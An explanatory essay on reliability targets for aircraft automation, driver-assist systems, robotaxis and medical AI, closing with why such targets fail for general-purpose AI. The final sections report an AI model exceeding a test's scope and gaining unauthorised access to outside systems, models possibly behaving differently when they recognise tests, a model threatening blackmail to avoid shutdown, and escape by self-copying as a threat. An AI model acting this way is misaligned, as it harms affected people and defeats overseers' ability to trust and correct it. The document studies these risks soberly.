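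The United States has no general standard for approving machine learning on aircraft, and the FAA decides case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker, on how to approve a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The software is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA favours starting with low-risk functions like this one and, for now, excludes models that keep learning in service.

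The FAA also worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs. It wants developers to measure, among other things, the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This is reasonable, because careful training does not guarantee a good model. But measured performance can support only modest claims about rare failures, so for critical functions regulators would probably need both kinds of evidence and a simpler backup system.

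### Whether a fixed limit is stricter

The one-in-a-billion limit is less demanding than it looks beside targets for self-driving cars, because it applies to each failure condition separately. The goal for all aircraft systems together is only moderately below the hourly risk to people in cars. Much of the strictness comes from the rules that accompany the limit, especially the ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, a car maker could not rely on one camera to detect pedestrians, even if the camera almost never failed.

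A fixed limit, unlike a relative target, doesn't loosen when people drive worse, and engineers can design a part to meet it before anyone knows how the whole vehicle will perform. But regulators have to choose the number, and the history of the aviation limit suggests they may base it on rough estimates and keep it because nothing has gone badly wrong.

The limit is easiest to apply to parts that wear out at known rates and fail independently. A car's brakes, steering and power supply are much like this, so road regulators could reasonably set fixed limits for them. Driving decisions are different because they can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. For example, Waymo's cars have driven into closed freeway lanes, an error that doesn't require any part to fail.

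A regulator could still count such mistakes and compare them with the aviation scale. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days in the autumn of 2026. If they drove 4 million miles a week at an average of 15 miles an hour, they drove for about 1.5 million hours in that time.

11 ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

If the regulator classed each entry as major because it significantly reduced the safety margin, the fleet would just meet the limit of 10⁻⁵. If the regulator classed each entry as hazardous because it was likely to kill a road worker, the rate would be about 70 times too high. A fixed limit removes the argument about which human driver to use for comparison, but the regulator still has to judge how severe each mistake is.

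Setting a fixed failure limit for self-driving cars would also require knowing which mistakes to count. Before they build an aircraft, airliner designers can list most of the ways a hydraulic pump can fail. Nobody had a similarly complete list for self-driving cars, and some failures, such as driving into flooded roads and closed lanes, became obvious only after they had happened.

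## Systems that depend on a human taking over

Regulators accept dangerous mistakes from many automated systems because a person is supposed to correct them. Pilots fly the aircraft when an autopilot disconnects, and the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to brake if the car fails to. A reliability target for such a system has to cover the person and the machine together.

uncaught failures per mile = system failures per mile × chance that the driver does not recover

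The table applies this to four imaginary cars.

| Miles between system failures | Failures the driver catches | Miles between uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 99% | 10 million |
| 1 million | 50% | 2 million |

The second car fails a tenth as often as the first, but its driver is ten times as likely to miss a failure, so the two cars are equally dangerous. Such a drop in attention is plausible. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would see the first car fail about once a year and the second about once a decade, and most people would stop expecting a failure after a few years without one.

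Better software still helps if attention falls more slowly than the failure rate. The driver of the fourth car misses half of all failures, but the car fails so rarely that it is twice as safe as the first two.

### Why people stop catching failures

The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to handle the rest, including emergencies. Even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Manual skills also fade without practice, but an operator who has to take over is usually dealing with an abnormal problem that requires more skill than normal operation.

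The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior. A driver who has to take over in a few seconds can't do that. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most operator training.

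Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over from an automated car at 70 mph in non-emergency conditions. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds when watching the road and 6.1 seconds when reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, long enough for the car to travel about 800 metres. UN Regulation 157 gives the driver of a Level 3 car at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, so it does not rely on every driver being ready.

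The driver of a Level 2 car may get no warning. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car that steered almost perfectly around a test track for about half an hour. It then headed for a stationary car or a bag in its lane without reacting. Of the 76 people, 21 crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits. People may trust a car more on a test track than on a real road, but the result shows that someone can watch a hazard approach and still wait for the car to deal with it.

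### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots train to take over from the autopilot, but some takeovers still go badly wrong. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, and the aircraft could still fly normally.

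According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude.

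The BEA also studied 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings on similar aircraft, and the crews had kept control in all of them. Thirteen cases are too few to show that crews would almost always keep control, because even if they lost it one time in five, they would still recover in all 13 cases about 5 percent of the time by chance.

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had to counteract automation that stayed active. A function called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the tail, and it relied on one sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

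Boeing's safety assessment treated unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

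If Boeing had expected some crews to fail to recover, aviation's severity classes would have required it to class the failure as catastrophic. The limit on the failure's probability would then have been 10,000 times stricter, and the ban on single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor. In service, crews recovered in one of three cases. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by switching off the motor that moved the tail, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

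### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft makers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. A study commissioned by EASA and led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR concluded in 2025 that this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots in today's cockpits. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. A resting pilot may also be groggy for several minutes after waking.

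Suppose each pilot misses 10 percent of the automation's failures. If their misses were independent, 1 percent of failures would get past both pilots, and removing one pilot would multiply the uncaught failures by ten. Air France 447 suggests that a second pilot adds less protection than that, because the same confusing instruments can mislead both. But the automation would still have to become more reliable to make up for the missing pilot, and the remaining pilot would then have even less practice at taking over.

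### US investigations of Tesla

Car drivers have much less training than airline pilots. Tesla sells two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.

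NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 crashes. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver braked in the last second or not at all.

Some of the crashes happened at emergency scenes on highways. The scenes were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, NHTSA found that every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the crash, much too late for a person to take over.

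The review included only crashes, so it can't show how many of Autopilot's mistakes drivers caught, or whether they would have crashed less without it. NHTSA also says that gaps in Tesla's data make the crash rate uncertain. But the agency concluded that the design was at fault, because Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that people could use almost anywhere. NHTSA called this a "critical safety gap". Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

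In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into FSD, covering 2.88 million cars, over traffic violations such as running red lights. It was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), by China's Xinhua news agency.

A second inquiry covers nine crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal. Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that, by Tesla's analysis, a newer version of its visibility check might have made a difference in three of them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, says the drivers may not have known that the car's vision was impaired or that they had to intervene. Even an attentive driver may not take over in time if the car gives no warning.

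### Tesla's claim of 5.1 million miles

Tesla argues that people using FSD crash much less often than other drivers. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles driven with FSD in North America, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla gives the US average as one every 699,000 miles, about seven times as often, but the two figures cover different roads, crashes and cars.

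According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, 64 percent of FSD miles in November 2025 were on highways. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* reports that, by Tesla's figures, the average American driver has a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles on other roads. With the same share of highway miles as FSD, that driver would have one about every 880,000 miles.

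0.64 ÷ 1.5 + 0.36 ÷ 0.505 = 1.14 collisions per million miles

Tesla counts only those of its crashes that set off an airbag or a similar single-use safety device. The US average also includes crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, a difference that two US senators complained about to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA found that only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, drivers would therefore have an airbag crash about every 1.7 million miles.

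3.3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.6 airbag crashes per million miles

The average American car is also more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. A better comparison is with people driving Teslas that have such safety features. They had a major collision about every 2.2 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

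| Compared with | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla published it | 699,000 | 7.3 times |
| US average on FSD's mix of roads | 880,000 | 5.8 times |
| US average, airbag crashes only | 1.7 million | 3 times |
| People driving Teslas with safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

The last row uses a 2026 figure of 5.3 million miles for FSD. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, makes the same comparison by road type and finds 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with FSD, an advantage of 1.7 to 3.2 times. This is the best evidence for FSD because the cars and the definition of a crash are the same in both groups.

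Tesla's comparison of crash rates with FSD and with manual driving could be misleading. Tesla admits that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the drive, and people may turn FSD off when conditions get hard. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a dangerous situation and crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual driving crash.

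Koopman adds that Tesla's computers sometimes send no data after the worst crashes, but the same happens with manually driven Teslas. He thinks a fair comparison could show that FSD is more dangerous than driving without it. The biases would have to be large to turn a reduction of 40 percent or more into an increase, but outsiders can't measure them because Tesla redacts its federal crash reports.

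None of these figures measures how well FSD would drive alone. If every major collision happened because the driver missed an FSD mistake, and drivers caught 90 percent of the mistakes that would otherwise have caused one, FSD alone would have a major collision every 510,000 miles. If they caught 99 percent, it would have one every 51,000 miles. Both rates would be worse than Tesla's US average. Tesla gives drivers' ability to take over as one reason for the low collision rate.

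By 2026 Tesla was claiming an eightfold advantage, 5.3 million miles against 660,000, according to Electrek. The newsletter Motorhead argues that safety is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose by 160 percent on highways and 186 percent on other roads, which Motorhead says is faster than mileage grew. Part of the decline in the overall average comes from a shift away from highways, whose share of FSD miles fell from 64 to 58 percent. That shift would raise an average driver's crash rate by about 7 percent.

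### Robotaxis with a safety monitor

Press estimates have made Tesla's robotaxis look worse than they probably were. The service began in Austin in 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat who could intervene. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) reported nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles. Fortune (2026) later reported 14 in an estimated 800,000 miles and calculated that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often as people, using a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

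But this comparison includes every reported robotaxi crash and only the human crashes reported to police. The 500,000-mile figure also counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Counted by vehicle, people have a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. If ordinary drivers would have reported Tesla's 14 crashes at the same rate as in the insurance institute's study (159 of 736), only about three would count.

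14 × 159 ÷ 736 ≈ 3 crashes in 800,000 miles, or 3.8 per million

Human drivers in the institute's cities had 4.06 per million, so the monitored robotaxis may have crashed about as often as people. Three crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, and the robotaxis' true rate could be higher because federal rules no longer require companies to report some minor collisions. Matching ordinary drivers would still be a disappointing result for a car with a trained person watching the road.

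Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By the end of September, Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. In October Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles. It estimated that human drivers would have caused nine injuries and four crashes that set off airbags over that distance, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

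Motorhead, however, counts one driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. If nine injury crashes were expected, one or none would still be very unlikely to happen by chance. But at the insurance institute's lower human rate, people would have had only 4.6, and one or none would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The record is promising, but it comes from slow streets and is about a hundredth the length of Waymo's.

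Humans still took over driving after the monitor was removed. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control.

### The dispute over hands-free driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for Level 2 systems in Europe and many other countries. Its introduction warns that the better a system is, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it. It also notes that a monitoring system can detect when drivers look away or let go of the wheel, but not when their minds wander.

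In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed looser rules for assisted driving, which let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but must keep them on elsewhere. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver who looks at the road may still not be ready to act. It also points out that the driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does, and that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems.

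Tesla considers the UN rules too strict. In its European submission, it asks to let drivers take their hands off the wheel on all roads as long as a camera can watch them. It also wants to let the car start a manoeuvre even after warning the driver to pay attention. Tesla argues that the rules prevent FSD from taking safe actions and discourage people from using a system that would reduce crashes.

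As evidence, Tesla reports that only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a warning about the driver's attention. That is still about 13 million. Tesla also reports 793,000 miles of European testing without a collision caused by FSD, but its own engineering drivers were supervising. Even people driving Teslas without FSD would average only about 0.4 major collisions over that distance.

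This evidence does not answer the safety council's objection, because a camera can't show whether someone is ready to take over. A regulator could find out by recruiting ordinary owners who have used the system for months and, as Victor and colleagues did, staging failures on a test track.

### Which target a supervised system should meet

A driver who doesn't use FSD can still have automatic emergency braking. The fairest relative target is therefore that people using a Level 2 system should cause no more harm than they would driving the same car on the same roads without it, with the other safety features still on. Tesla's comparison by type of road comes close to this. The US average is much too easy a target for a new car.

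Regulators need separate estimates of how often the system fails and how often drivers recover, in addition to a joint target. Otherwise, a maker could meet the joint target with poor software and unusually careful drivers, then sell the car to less careful ones. Regulation 171 already defines "controllability" as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided in a hazardous situation. Makers could measure it with ordinary drivers and repeat the test when the software becomes much more reliable, because drivers are then likely to pay less attention.

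Some failures happen too fast for anyone to catch. Bainbridge argued that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Similarly, a maker seeking approval should not assume that drivers will catch a failure that gives them two seconds to react. Boeing made a similar assumption about trained pilots, who had to deal with several alarms at once.

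This rule could ban a system that reduces crashes overall if it were applied to cars already on the road. If good data show that people crash half as often when using a system, a regulator should allow it to stay in use and order fixes for its faults. The stricter rule makes more sense for a new system with no such record.

For many cars, a simpler option is to have the person drive while the computer monitors the road. Automatic emergency braking works this way. The driver stays in practice, and the computer's monitoring doesn't deteriorate after half an hour, as a person's can.

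## Whether reliability targets extend to medicine and general-purpose AI

Experience with cars and aircraft suggests that a reliability target works under six conditions.

1. The system has a defined task, so an assessor can tell when it goes beyond that task.
2. People can count the harm it causes, and the miles, flights or patients over which the harm could have occurred.
3. It has a fair comparator, such as people doing the same task in the same conditions, or a fixed limit that regulators have good reason to accept.
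4. It will work in conditions like those in which it earned its record.
5. One failure does limited damage.
6. Someone can stop the system, and people can manage without it.

A system can partly meet these conditions. Waymo's cars have a defined task and countable crashes, but freeway closures showed that driving conditions vary more than the cars' record covered. A regulator can often compensate when a condition is only weakly met, for instance by limiting the size of a fleet whose cars all share software. Some medical AI systems meet the conditions at least as well as robotaxis do. General-purpose AI, meaning models that can attempt almost any task described in words, meets few of them.

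### Non-inferiority trials

Medical researchers can make fairer comparisons than road analysts can, because they can randomly assign which patients get the AI. Apart from the AI, the two groups then differ only by chance. An analyst comparing Waymo with human drivers has to adjust for differences in streets, crash reporting and many other factors.

A new method that is cheaper or quicker may be worth having even if it is no better than the old one. Researchers test such methods in non-inferiority trials. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest loss of performance they would accept. The new method passes only if the whole confidence interval for its loss of performance stays within that margin.

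Suppose radiologists miss 20 cancers in every 10,000 patients and the margin is 20 percent, so the AI may miss at most 24. Three trials might turn out as follows.

| Cancers the AI missed per 10,000 | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 to 27 | Fails |
| 21 | 19 to 23 | Passes |
| 17 | 15 to 19 | Passes, and is better than radiologists |

The AI that missed 18 fails because its trial was too small to rule out a rate above 24. The one that missed 21 passes even though it is probably slightly worse than radiologists. A non-inferiority margin is therefore a relative target that lets the system do somewhat worse than people. With a 20 percent margin, the limit is *r* ≤ 1.2 × *h*, which is looser than any target road regulators have proposed.

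Margins can also compound. If each new system is allowed to miss up to 20 percent more cancers than the one before it, the fourth could miss twice as many as the original radiologists.

1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial used a 20 percent margin to test AI-supported breast screening on almost 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

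The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening passed because the whole interval was below the allowed margin of 1.20, but the trial did not show that it was better.

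AI-supported screening passed narrowly because interval cancers are rare. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With so few cases, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 1.35 times the measured ratio.

1.20 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.89

The AI group therefore needed about 11 percent fewer interval cancers than the other group to pass a test that tolerates 20 percent more.

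Screening with AI also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The extra detection probably helped some women, because the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and no more false alarms. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

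The trial result applies to version 1.7 of the software and the radiologists together, as crash rates for a supervised car apply to the car and its driver. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, but did no better on interval cancers. Version 2.1 seems better overall, but a clinic that installs it is no longer using the system tested in the trial, so someone has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies, as with Waymo's updates.

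### Eye screening without a doctor

The eye-screening system IDx-DR works without a doctor. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and tells clinic staff whether to refer the patient to a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites.

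The trial had absolute targets, which the researchers had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration. The system should flag more than 85 percent of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5 percent of everyone else (its specificity). The developers froze the software before the trial began. Its sensitivity was 87.2 percent and its specificity 90.7 percent, although the confidence interval for sensitivity went down to 81.8 percent, so the true figure could be below the target. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had found only 33 to 73 percent of cases by the same standard. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis on its own in any field of medicine.

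An almost identical system had detected 97 percent of cases in the laboratory, so the share of missed cases was about four times higher in clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute this partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to the photographers, who were clinic staff with four hours of training.

Results in later use depended even more on getting usable photographs. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, followed 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre where staff did not dilate patients' pupils, though about a quarter of participants in the American trial had needed dilation. IDx-DR rejected the images of 25.5 percent of patients, and another 7.8 percent lacked a full set. Its sensitivity was 90 percent for patients whose images it could read, but only 53 percent for all patients.

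The lower figure counts everyone without a result as a missed case, which is too harsh if the clinic refers those patients to a specialist. Of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, the system wrongly cleared only 18.

(313 − 18) ÷ 313 = 94 percent

But 900 of the 1,716 patients would still need a specialist, so the system would save slightly less than half of the examinations. A referral also helps only patients who follow it up, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. A reliability target for eye screening should therefore cover every step from photograph to treatment. AI seems to improve this process, at least for young people. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) found in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* that more of them got both screening and follow-up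 with AI.

IDx-DR fits the six conditions well, despite its uneven record. It can return only a few results, each mistake affects one patient, and a clinic can go back to referring everyone. Its maker also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional. Fewer than 5 percent of American patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*.

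### Microsoft's simulated cases

Diagnosing any patient who comes in is a much broader task. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
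|---|---|---|
| 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference materials, which partly answers a complaint by Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) in *AI vs doctors*. Their complaint was about an earlier version of the study, in which 21 physicians without textbooks or colleagues got 20 percent right. But specialists and teams usually handle such hard cases, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study did not include them.

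The advantage is too large to dismiss, but it does not show that patients would be healthier. Doctors had already examined the real patients and recorded what they found, so MAI-DxO did not have to get the facts from someone who was frightened, confused or leaving things out. The emergency cases all came from patients the hospital admitted, so the study can't show what the system would do with the many people who turn out to have nothing serious. If 100 of 10,000 people with headaches had a dangerous illness, and the system wrongly suspected one in 5 percent of the others, it would raise 495 false alarms.

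9,900 × 0.05 = 495 people sent for needless tests

A study of admitted patients would miss all 495. Some wrong diagnoses don't change treatment and others kill, so nobody can derive a rate of harm or a reliability target from the 17 percent of hard cases that MAI-DxO got wrong.

Researchers are starting to test medical AI on real patients and their records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in tests that included the records of real emergency patients. According to Inc. Russia, Google has tested its AMIE system during urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans to compare its system's advice with doctors' decisions for consenting patients at a Boston hospital. If that comparison goes well, a randomised trial could set a margin for deaths and serious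 missed diagnoses, as MASAI did for interval cancers. The target would then apply to a defined use, such as second opinions on admitted patients.

### The case for limiting AI by task

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the general-purpose model inside it. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 78.9 percent of the hard cases right with only a short prompt. A company can thus build a product for a limited task from a general-purpose model, and some researchers think society should use advanced AI mainly this way.

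In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected very capable AI to be a large collection of services, each completing a bounded task with limited time and resources, rather than the single agent pursuing its own long-term goals that many writers had assumed. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns a translation and stops. Making it better at translating doesn't require giving it any wider aim. Drexler thought that such services could even develop new AI. People could then have superhuman abilities in every field without giving any one system general authority.

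Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position from a different starting point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and argue that its power matters more than its intelligence. Organisations can limit that power with methods they already use for other technology, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the rule of "least privilege", under which a system gets only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system will have to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

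A task limit is easier to enforce for IDx-DR than for a general-purpose model, because IDx-DR can only assess a photograph. A general-purpose model's limits are often only written instructions, which it may not follow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

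The institute was testing the model's hacking ability, with Anthropic's usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on, so these runs are weak evidence of how often the model exceeds its limits in ordinary use. They do show that stating a task clearly is not enough to keep a model within it. The institute no longer allows internet access by default, in line with the rule of least privilege. But customers want AI agents that can read their email, change their files and use the web, and every extra permission makes the task harder to limit.

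### Why targets fail for general-purpose models

Driving has an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. General-purpose AI has no similar unit, since one request may take a second and another may take an agent all day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters. The company searched its records for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests, and found three in an early search and a fourth later. The table also includes the British tests, which involved a wider range of unsanctioned actions.

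| Exposure | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the British test | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Transcripts of hacking tests in the first search | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts that a filter flagged in the wider search | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is the most reassuring, but it probably includes many transcripts in which the model had no internet access and couldn't have broken into anything, which is like counting a car's parked hours as driving. A company could meet almost any target if it could choose its own unit.

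Regulators also have no human baseline for the gravest harms. They could compare a model's code with programmers' code by counting security flaws, or its medical advice with doctors' advice. But they can't measure how often people cause the disasters that worry AI researchers most, such as an AI evading human control and copying itself to other computers, which no person can do.

Reliability targets also depend on a system behaving the same way in tests and in use. By the zero-event rule, three million test runs without a failure would put a model's failure rate below one in a million, but only if the model could not distinguish tests from real work. Human drivers are often more careful with an examiner in the car, and a general-purpose model might likewise be more careful when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, lists as one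 limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for AI scheming because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In a well-known experiment, a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. The experiment shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic itself says that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it.

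Finally, regulators learn from failures that are small enough to recover from. California was able to take Waymo's cars off the freeway before anyone was hurt. If an AI system helped someone release a deadly virus, withdrawing the system would not stop the virus from spreading. Millions of people have used chatbots for about four years without such a catastrophe, but that is little reassurance, because the zero-event rule shows only that the average rate is below about three every four years.

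These objections apply most strongly to catastrophes and to models with wide access. They do not rule out targets for a particular use of a general-purpose model, such as answering questions about a bus timetable, where mistakes can be counted and are mostly harmless.

### Numerical risk thresholds

Some researchers want to set numerical limits on catastrophic risk from AI, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a goal of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined the idea for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as being able to give real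 help to someone who is making a biological weapon.

A risk threshold for AI could work like aviation's, which is divided among many failure conditions. Suppose a government tolerates a one-in-10,000 chance per year that AI causes an accident that kills 1,000 people. If ten companies share that allowance equally, and each has ten ways of causing such an accident, each way is allowed a one-in-a-million chance per year.

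10⁻⁴ ÷ (10 × 10) = 10⁻⁶ per year

Dividing the target among companies is easy, but nobody can yet tell whether a company meets its share. Aircraft engineers know how often pumps fail, but nobody has comparable records of how often a model conceals its abilities or sabotages its developers' work. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

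Operating records make it possible to check estimates of nuclear accident risk. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores, and the world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. That is one damaged core in about 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate that the American goal allows, although most of those reactors were never subject to it. With AI, it might not be possible to correct an estimate until the accident that the threshold was supposed to prevent has already happened.

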